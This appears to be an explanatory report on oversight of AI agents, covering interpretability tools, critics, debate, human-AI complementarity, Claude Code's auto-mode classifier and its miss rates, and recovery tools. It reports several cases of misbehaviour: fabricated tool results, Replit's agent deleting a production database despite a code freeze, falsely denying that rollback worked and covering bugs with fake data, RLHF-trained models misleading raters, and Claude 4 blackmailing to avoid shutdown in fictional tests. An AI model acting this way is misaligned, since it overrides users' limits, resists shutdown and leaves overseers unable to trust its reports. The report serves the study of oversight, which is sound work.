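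Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by examining the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning these into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. An overseer then reads short descriptions of what the model appeared to be representing at chosen points in its work.

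This can reveal information that isn't in the trace. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with other interpretability tools identified the motivation less than 3% of the time. Auditors with the new tool did so 12% to 15% of the time, so they still failed in most attempts. The article doesn't specify whether the auditors were people or AI agents.

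In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used the method to look for invented results, a fault that overseers often face. They gave a model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which would have alerted a reader to the invention. The results varied too much between training runs for them to compare versions of the method with this test.

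The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes mention details that aren't in the text, which a reader can check, and they may misdescribe the model's reasoning, which is much harder to check. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, with the standard training method, descriptions became more useful as training went on but also included more unsupported details. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. It also says the method costs too much to run on every word of a long transcript.

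Tests on ordinary behaviour have been less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from models responding to realistic requests. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. They asked an AI agent to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations, including Anthropic's, made the agent more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that caused it, but they stated the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

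Renaming the inputs and running the model again settled the question directly. *AuditBench* (2026) also supports testing from the outside. It gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours, and the investigator did best with tools that generated varied prompts for them. Some tools that performed well when tested alone didn't help the investigator.

The investigators in these tests were AI agents, so there is little evidence on whether interpretability tools help people. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), human participants had 30 minutes to look for internal features linked to a text classifier's mistakes, but the task was open-ended, so it doesn't show what share of faults people catch. Most organisations couldn't use these tools because commercial developers don't give customers access to their models' activations.

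### Does checking mean doing the work again?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, raise an objection that applies to all these tools. They write about British policing, where official guidance relies heavily on human review. An officer who receives a risk score from a purpose-built system can add context that the system lacks, but a general-purpose model that writes an intelligence summary does the analyst's own job. To find an error in the summary, they argue, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. Working it out repeats the work that the AI was supposed to save, but a reviewer who skips this step hasn't really checked the summary. They therefore call it "incoherent" to promise both the full savings of automation and the full protection of human judgement.

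The objection depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work:

time with AI = time to check + (share of outputs rejected × time to do the work by hand)

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and the reviewer rejects one AI draft in five. Rewriting the rejected drafts by hand adds an average of 12 minutes per report. If checking a draft takes 15 minutes, the average total is 27 minutes, less than half the time needed to write the report by hand. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, and the organisation would be better off without the AI.

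Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes many attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 is an answer takes one multiplication. Claims with exact sources can also be easy to check. A reader can check the 31.3% figure for abandoned carts by looking at three numbers, without repeating the analysis. File comparisons make small changes easy to check too. A list of the files that changed when the agent unpacked the archive could have shown Grigorev that the state file was different. But if an agent rewrites a whole program, the comparison is as long as the program.

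Good automated tests make code easier to check, because a computer can run hundreds of them in seconds, but a person still has to decide whether they cover what matters and check for the right things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the code with silent defects passed the tests provided. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, who found that AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

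The objection therefore goes too far as a claim about finding errors. A reviewer can reject a summary after finding one sentence that contradicts its source, without knowing what the correct summary would be. The objection is much more convincing as a claim about confirming that nothing important is wrong. In the Magentic-UI study, anyone could open a recipe and see whether it was an appetiser with tuna, but they had to search the site again to know whether the list included every such recipe. One participant in the later study said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

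Omissions can matter a great deal in policing. Relins and Birks give the example of a supervisor who reads an AI summary of an incident to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Citations would let the supervisor check every sentence in the summary, but they wouldn't point to facts it left out. Reading the original report of a single incident may take only a few minutes and still be quicker than writing a summary, but reading the originals is most of the work of synthesizing a thousand reports. A police force that expects its officers to catch omissions has to give them time to read the originals and subtract that time from the hours it claims the AI saves.

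## Can another AI find the faults for the overseer?

A reviewer could have a second AI read a thousand originals for them and report what the first AI got wrong or left out. But the second AI also makes mistakes, so the reviewer has to judge its reports as well as the first AI's work. Developers have tried three arrangements. In the first, an AI critic points out possible errors and leaves the judgement to a person. In the second, an AI assistant divides the judgement into smaller questions and asks the person the ones it is unsure about. In the third, an automated check decides most cases and passes the rest to a person.

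### Critics and debates

A critic is a model that reads another model's output and lists what may be wrong with it. The person decides which criticisms are right and whether to accept, correct or reject the output. In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critics that report more real errors also tend to report more imaginary ones, which the person has to investigate too.

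In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, which gives a person a second AI that challenges the first. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question, replying to each other over several rounds, and the person then picks an answer. The researchers assumed that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. A year later, debate helped in an experiment where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

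Two newer experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across five conditions and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. People in the debate condition gave an answer, read a debate with three short turns per side, and answered again. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream COVID-19 science, judged claims about COVID-19 and could ask the debaters questions.

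| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debate group's rise was statistically significant, but that group started lower and so had more room to improve. The final gap of about nine points between the two groups could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues have the stronger result, because they collected 448 sessions of each kind and their final ten-point gap was significant. They also show how a single adviser does harm, since people who started with the right answer switched about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

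When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to the more confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% for individuals to 65.3% for groups. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

These comparisons make debate look better than they should, because few people would keep using an adviser that was wrong half the time. If an AI is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer will be too, and debate has to improve on that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a more realistic test. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and told them that the AI was right most of the time. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Everyone could question the AI freely, and half the participants first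 read its arguments for both possible answers.

People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right and the others got 69%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI alone scored 75%. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, but this finding comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI had been wrong. In 20 of the 72, the AI simply gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, the participant overcame the AI's error by drawing out contradictions, piecing together the answer from several replies, or both. Participants had been told how to question the AI this way, including by asking for specific facts before asking for an answer and testing each possible answer in a fresh conversation.

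### Dividing the judgement into parts

An overseer may be able to answer part of a question even if the whole is too hard. In subtask delegation, an AI divides the question into parts, answers each one and estimates how confident it is in each answer. The overseer answers the parts where the AI's confidence is low and can change its other answers. The AI then combines all the answers into a verdict.

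In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required web searches, by 25 on questions about long texts, and by 18 on very hard academic questions. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about deception. These figures come from only about 120 questions across eight datasets, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

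A plausible explanation for the failure on deception is that the AI tended to ask what a conversation was about instead of whether the assistant in it was behaving deceptively. A person could answer every question correctly and still have no evidence about deception. Because the AI divided up the judgement, it also decided what the overseer would look at.

### Better agreement, fewer corrections

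Shi and colleagues, whose October 2026 study showed that people and AI often miss the same items, also tested whether AI assistance helps people catch the AI's errors. For each of the 3,957 items, they collected three judgements from people working alone and three under each of two kinds of assistance, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. They again took the most common judgement in each set of three as the committee's answer.

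The paper defines the opportunity as the share of items where the committee is right and the AI is wrong, so choosing the human answer would correct an error. The risk is the share where the AI is right and the committee is wrong, so choosing the human answer would introduce an error. For people working alone and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%.

Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or the AI would be right whenever either was:

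accuracy with perfect selection = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

In the first kind of assistance, raters saw up to three answers that Sonnet rated most likely, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to make raters less likely to defer to its top answer. In the second, Google's Gemini model divided the item into parts, as in the method Xu and colleagues used, but also had to explain how each part was relevant to the question.

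Neither changed overall accuracy much. It went from 62.5% to 61.7% with suggested answers and to 64.5% with the divided questions. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's divided questions. Converting the published percentages for Sonnet into counts per 1,000 items shows how the average hid this:

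| Outcome per 1,000 items | People alone | People with suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the people right | 127 | 71 |
| Only the AI right | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |

With suggestions, people made 48 fewer errors on items the AI got right and 56 more on items it got wrong, so the total number of correct answers barely changed. But these committees corrected only about a fifth of the AI's errors, down from more than a third. Even if someone always chose the better of the human and AI answers, accuracy would now reach only about 72%, instead of 78%.

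In one example, an AI assistant's answer about eating disorders assumed the user was male. When the user asked for a definite answer about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. All three people working alone judged this deceptive, which was the official answer. The three raters with assistance saw a reason for each verdict, and two of them chose "not deceptive". Across this dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

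Splitting a question into parts could also lead people to a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. One item asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after a Danish singer and a Danish producer. One of the three people working alone found the director, Nicolas Winding Refn. The AI also had the right answer, but it showed raters only the intermediate questions, some with its answers already filled in. The three raters each started from a different filled-in answer and arrived at a different wrong director. On another dataset, the AI had filled in 96% of the parts, so people were again mostly reviewing its answers.

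The comparison between assisted and unassisted people is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record showing that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Part of the loss also came from the assistants' lack of web search on two datasets, where the AI models used for comparison could search. On one of these, a set of factual questions, suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, and an assistant with a search engine might have lowered it much less.

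Still, under both methods, accuracy fell on the AI's errors and rose on its correct answers, as it would if people were deferring to the assistants. Accuracy also fell on detailed plans for unsafe household-robot tasks, where web search was unlikely to matter. People were right 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with divided questions.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

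Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a form of help that avoided this loss. Their AI fact-checker took a sentence from a chatbot's answer, split it into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of people, using only sentences where the AI's confidence was low.

When people saw everything, including the verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had judged wrongly. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so they could still be useful when the AI misinterpreted them. A one-round debate, which showed people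 the case for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed them.

With practice, the same pool of raters became much better at the task, scoring 82.7% alone in a later round compared with 75.1% at first. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them significantly worse. An organisation that tests an assistant on new reviewers therefore can't assume it will still help them a few months later.

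### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

An AI can also reduce an overseer's work by deciding the cases where its confidence is high. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. When 62% or fewer of the runs agreed, people decided instead.

| Sentences | AI right | Majority of people right |
|---|---|---|
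| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 least certain | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the doubtful sentences, so the combination was right on 89.3%. The gain follows from a short calculation:

gain over AI alone = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here, people received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, so overall accuracy rose by about 1.6 points. If people are no better than the AI on the doubtful cases, there is no gain, however uncertain the AI is. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

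Adding the web evidence raised the result to 91.3%, but some of the gain probably came from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part before. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance. Both results show complementarity, which the meta-analysis of human and AI combinations did not find on average.

Shi and colleagues had far less success on their safety tasks. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer, with several rules for choosing between the person and the AI. Even when they counted only the rule that turned out best for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone. Some pairings improved slightly. On the items set aside for testing, Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and combining it with people working alone gave 68.0%. Always choosing the better answer of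 the two would have given 79.1%.

The selection failed because confidence poorly predicted who was right. If one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the correct one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful but leaves many confident errors. On unsafe household-robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 items that people got right, so a rule that trusts agreement between attempts kept the AI's answer on all 39.

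The researchers also asked a language model to decide from the question alone whether a person or an AI should answer it. Its choices did no better on average than using the AI for everything. They were also inconsistent, changing on 20 of 54 logic puzzles after the researchers added some examples to the model's instructions.

### How Claude Code's automated check works

Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic made the default in August 2026, is an automated check in everyday use. It decides whether an agent may take its next action, which is a narrower job than judging whether the agent's finished work is correct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides.

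Actions with little potential for damage skip the classifier. The agent can freely read and search files, and can edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. The classifier, which is also an AI model, examines most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the actions, such as the contents of a file or web page, which might contain hostile instructions.

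It works in two passes. The first is quick, gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the action and either confirms the block or lets it through. More than twenty default rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or credentials, or interfere with shared systems and other people's work.

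The classifier also has to decide what the user authorised. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly allow an agent to delete branches from a shared server, so the classifier should block the deletion. Anthropic reports that in one of its own sessions, the classifier stopped an agent from deleting jobs that were using hundreds of processors to train AI models.

After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, or stops if it is running unattended. The fact-checker referred uncertain cases to people, but here a person gets involved only after a block, so nobody is asked about an action the classifier wrongly allows.

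In March 2026, Anthropic published two error rates for the classifier. In 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

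Suppose ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. A user who reviewed every block would check about 48 actions instead of thousands, and about one in six would be dangerous. This uses a person's attention much better than a permission prompt for every command, but about two dangerous actions would still run.

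Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, an outside safety company. On Apollo's artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in ordinary use.

The classifier's restricted view also prevents it from detecting some kinds of error. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if it has too little information about the user's systems. It would not have seen inside the archive that Grigorev's agent unpacked, so it could not have directly detected that the state file had changed. It might still have blocked `terraform destroy`, because he had asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. But if the agent had then asked him for permission, he would probably have given it.

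### What the production figures can show

In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm, against 2.4% with auto mode. This comparison has several selection problems. The most important is that it doesn't show how often harm occurs in all sessions:

rate of harm in all sessions = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm + harm in sessions that nobody flagged

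Suppose the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher share. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would have the lower share. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or explain what causes a flag. If an action that the classifier blocks can cause a flag, many flagged auto mode sessions would be cases where the classifier had prevented the harm, which would lower the percentage of flagged auto mode sessions with serious harm.

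Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and the users who chose it may have been more experienced. The sample covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Many people who approved actions manually had set up rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt, so a "manual" session could include harmful actions that no person had reviewed.

A smaller concern is that an AI model graded the sessions. If it graded both groups equally well, its mistakes would probably not create the gap, but Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with human graders. The gap did appear at every level of severity Anthropic tested. The production figures are compatible with auto mode being safer than ordinary manual approval, but they can't establish how much safer, or even rule out that it is less safe.

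Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and concedes in its March article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Some customers already use auto mode selectively, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses it for most tasks but checks each action by hand when working with Terraform, AWS or other live systems. Engineers at two other companies keep control of messages and code reviews that go to other people.

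This advice works only if the user knows in advance that the stakes are high. The Gusto engineer can judge the stakes by the tools involved, since any session with Terraform could affect live systems. Someone who judges by the task could easily misjudge them. Grigorev, for example, thought he was removing a few duplicates from a new website.

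## What can an overseer do once a fault is found?

What an overseer can do about a fault depends largely on how early they find it. If they spot a mistake in an agent's plan, they can correct it by changing a few words. If the agent has already acted, they may need to restore from a backup, and a backup won't help if the agent has sent an email.

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft web agent whose users missed the errors in the aquarium prices, has tools for several of these stages. The paper *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tools work and what the 12 people in those sessions thought of them.

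### Before the agent acts

Magentic-UI turns a request into a plan, a list of steps in plain English. The user can rewrite any step or ask for changes in the chat, and the agent does nothing until the user accepts the plan. For example, if the agent plans to look for a Surface laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one can change the site in the plan. That takes seconds, whereas the agent might spend a few minutes to several hours on a task before the user sees that it went wrong.

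Editing a plan works only if the fault is visible in the plan and the agent follows the edited version. Many participants changed their plans, usually to add a preference, and several thought the agent followed them faithfully. But three were disappointed that it didn't adopt their changes, and one complained that "it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". A plan also can't reveal problems that arise only during the work. Even with a perfect aquarium plan, the agent would still have failed to find the youth price and made one up.

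Narrowing an agent's permissions can limit the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in isolated containers, away from the user's files and logged-in accounts. The user can also list the websites the agent may visit. The agent must then get approval to visit any other site.

Permissions protect people only if software outside the agent enforces them, because an agent can disregard an instruction. They also can't help when the agent needs dangerous access to do its job. An agent that tidies a database must be able to delete rows, and the same permission lets it delete the wrong ones. If the user makes the permissions very narrow, the agent will ask for exceptions so often that the user may develop approval fatigue.

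### While the agent is working

Magentic-UI's users can pause the agent at any time, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. One participant said watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Pausing can also leave a job half done, as when Grigorev stopped his agent and then had to remove the duplicates it had created.

An overseer can refuse an action without watching the agent constantly, because the agent stops and asks. In Magentic-UI, when the agent asks depends on whether the user could reverse the action. For example, it always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. Clicking a button might be harmless or might place an order, so a separate AI model decides whether to ask. If that model wrongly judges a click to be harmless, the agent proceeds without giving the user a chance to refuse.

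Six participants didn't think the agent needed to prompt them before adding something to a shopping cart, while two preferred more prompts than were strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. An overseer who answers no prevents one action but doesn't tell the agent what to do instead.

Taking over lets the user do a step themselves. Someone booking a shuttle can take control of the agent's browser, choose a different seat and hand control back. The user must tell the agent what they changed, which the interface reminds them to do, or the agent may carry on as if nothing had happened. Taking over only works if the user can do the step, and two participants couldn't get past a website's CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs.

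Taking over at the current step doesn't correct a mistake from ten steps earlier. Four participants asked for a way to change a step the agent had already finished and rerun the task from there.

### Going back to an earlier message

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does this, AGDebugger, which they describe in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*. It is for developers who work with teams of AI agents that message one another. The team in their study had five agents. An Orchestrator planned and gave instructions, a Web Surfer used the browser, a File Surfer read documents, and two others wrote and ran code.

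The researchers chose two questions that this team of agents consistently got wrong. One was how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The correct answer is 519, but the agents gave a different number after exchanging 71 messages totaling more than 6,000 words.

Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves a checkpoint, a record of the state of every agent in the team. For the Web Surfer, this includes the address of the page and how far down it had scrolled. A user who finds a bad message can rewrite it. AGDebugger then returns all the agents to the checkpoint from that moment and delivers the new message, and the agents continue. AGDebugger keeps the old conversation beside the new one so the user can compare them. The user can also go back to a checkpoint without changing anything, to see what happens on a second attempt.

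In the baseball example, the Orchestrator had told the Web Surfer to identify the player with the most walks and report his at-bats. One user edited this instruction to tell the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks and read the first row.

Epperson and colleagues first asked six people to find the errors in two failed runs, with 15 minutes for each. The participants used AGDebugger for one run and a simpler version, which couldn't go back to an earlier point in the run, for the other. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger, but the group described the errors equally well with both. Participants spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they edited anything.

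The researchers then gave eight new people a list of the errors the first group had found. Each had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one of the two questions. They valued going back and editing most, rating it 4.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for both sending new messages and a visual overview of the conversation. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified one, and five changed the plan.

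Only two of the eight participants got the agents to produce the exact right answer. With so few people, the underlying success rate could be from about 3% to 65%. Nobody attempted this part without AGDebugger, so the study can't show whether the tool helped. The questions were also unusually hard for these agents, and half an hour may have been too short.

### Why understanding a fault may not repair it

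The eight participants started with a list of what had gone wrong, so poor diagnosis doesn't fully explain why six of them failed. Many also said editing messages helped them understand the agents. But they could understand why the agents failed without knowing how to word a message that would correct them.

Participants struggled partly because they didn't know how each agent handled instructions. Some told the Web Surfer to visit three websites before replying, but it could do only one thing per instruction. A change late in a long conversation may also have little effect, because the model still reads the agents' earlier messages. Both successful participants edited messages near the beginning. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other had them sort the table first. Another participant wrote "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE" after several edits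 had failed.

Participants also found it hard to tell whether an edit had worked, because the same instruction can produce different results each time. Suppose the agents would get the right answer in 10% of reruns even if nobody changed anything. Someone who tries five useless edits has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing at least one success, and may believe an edit fixed the problem. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times to check whether it works.

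The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* found repair much easier and fixed most of the defects they recognised. They could change the faulty line of code themselves, while AGDebugger's users could only change an instruction and see how the agents responded.

Someone who just wants the number of at-bats can more easily open the table, sort it and read 519. That corrects the answer but leaves the agents as unreliable as before. A developer needs a change that will still work on the next question.

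An experiment by Mozannar and colleagues suggests how much the right help can achieve. They tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from the same benchmark. The agents got 30.3% right on their own and 51.9% with help from an AI model that played the user and had a human-written solution to each question. They asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agents failed to give one, so some of the gain came from replacing the agents' work instead of steering it. In practice, an overseer who already had the solution would seldom need the agents.

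### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in a chat. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

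Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. But nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze. The agent could also reach the live data while working on the app, because the preview and the live app shared one database. SaaStr admits it had never considered this possibility.

Lemkin then asked about recovery. Replit had a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint. In a post of 19 July, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he wrote that the agent had told him rollbacks didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He used the rollback anyway, and it worked.

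The Stack found that the correct information was already public, in a Replit quick-start guide that described a rollback that reversed "any database changes". SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, so it may simply have produced a plausible answer to a question it had no means of answering. The effect on Lemkin was the same either way, and SaaStr writes that the false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

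News reports, including one in Fortune (2025), repeated the agent's explanation that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. This explanation deserves no more trust than the claim about backups, because both came from the agent. A log of the commands that ran would be better evidence.

If an agent wrongly reports that recovery is impossible, the owner may give up, or start rebuilding and let the backup expire. A false report of success could be worse, because the owner would stop looking. The day before the post about the rollback, Lemkin had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and he later described a 4,000-record database of people who didn't exist. An agent could make an empty table look restored by filling it with invented executives. The owner therefore needs to check with the provider, not the agent, which backups exist, and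 to compare the recovered records with something the agent didn't write, such as an old export. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known better.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, improved its restore function and gave the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.

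Separating the databases is probably the most important of these changes, because it keeps the agent away from live data whatever it concludes. Access to the documentation should make the agent's answers about recovery more accurate, but an owner who uses those answers still depends on the agent to be right. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and wrote that the agent broke his freeze again seconds after the post.

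### What a backup can't restore

An owner can rely on a backup only if it predates the fault, the agent can't delete it and the owner knows it exists. The agent could delete Grigorev's own backups, and he didn't know about the copy that saved him.

Backups also expire. According to Replit's current *Data recovery* documentation page, customers on the Core plan can restore a production database to any point in the past seven days, while those on the Pro and Teams plans have 28 days. A customer who discovers a silent defect after ten days can restore the database to a point before the defect only on the Pro or Teams plan.

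The page also warns that the app's code and its production database have to be restored separately. Someone who restores only the database may end up with code that expects data the older version doesn't have. Restoring also discards the good changes made since the chosen moment. If 200 customers signed up after an agent corrupted some prices, the owner has to save their records before restoring the database, or correct the prices by hand.

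Some actions can't be undone. Epperson and colleagues give the example of a sent email, which AGDebugger can remove from the agents' history but not from the recipient's inbox. The overseer can then only compensate, for instance by sending a correction, cancelling an order or changing a password that the agent exposed. To do this, they need a reliable record of what the agent did and whom it affected. Even then, the recipient may already have acted on the first email, and a new password won't retrieve data that someone has copied. A short delay before an email is sent can give the overseer time to stop it.

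### When raters reward the wrong answer

Restoring a deleted database doesn't change the model that deleted it, and the model may make the same mistake in someone else's project. Usually only developers can correct the model itself, and one way they do this is with human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second one scores highly.

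Training a model on human ratings rewards whatever raters approve of, including errors they miss. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it answers in a plain style and 70% of the time when it answers in a confident one. Raters approve every correct answer. They catch half the errors in plain answers but only a fifth in confident ones.

approval rate = share right + (share wrong × share of errors missed)

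plain style: 80% + (20% × 50%) = 90%

confident style: 70% + (30% × 80%) = 94%

Training on these ratings would favour the confident style, even though confident answers are wrong more often. It would also make the model's errors harder for the next overseer to catch.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people limited time to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The researchers hadn't told the models to mislead anyone. The models are now old, but the researchers attributed the effect to raters' mistakes, so newer models trained on flawed ratings could have the same problem.

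### Do corrections carry over to new situations?

Developers can also train a model on examples of the behaviour they want. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* after Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

They first looked for the cause and concluded that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. They thought the model had therefore learned little about how to behave as an agent with tools and fell back on what it had absorbed from the internet, including stories about dangerous AI. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

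| Examples used in training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| An AI advising people on their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

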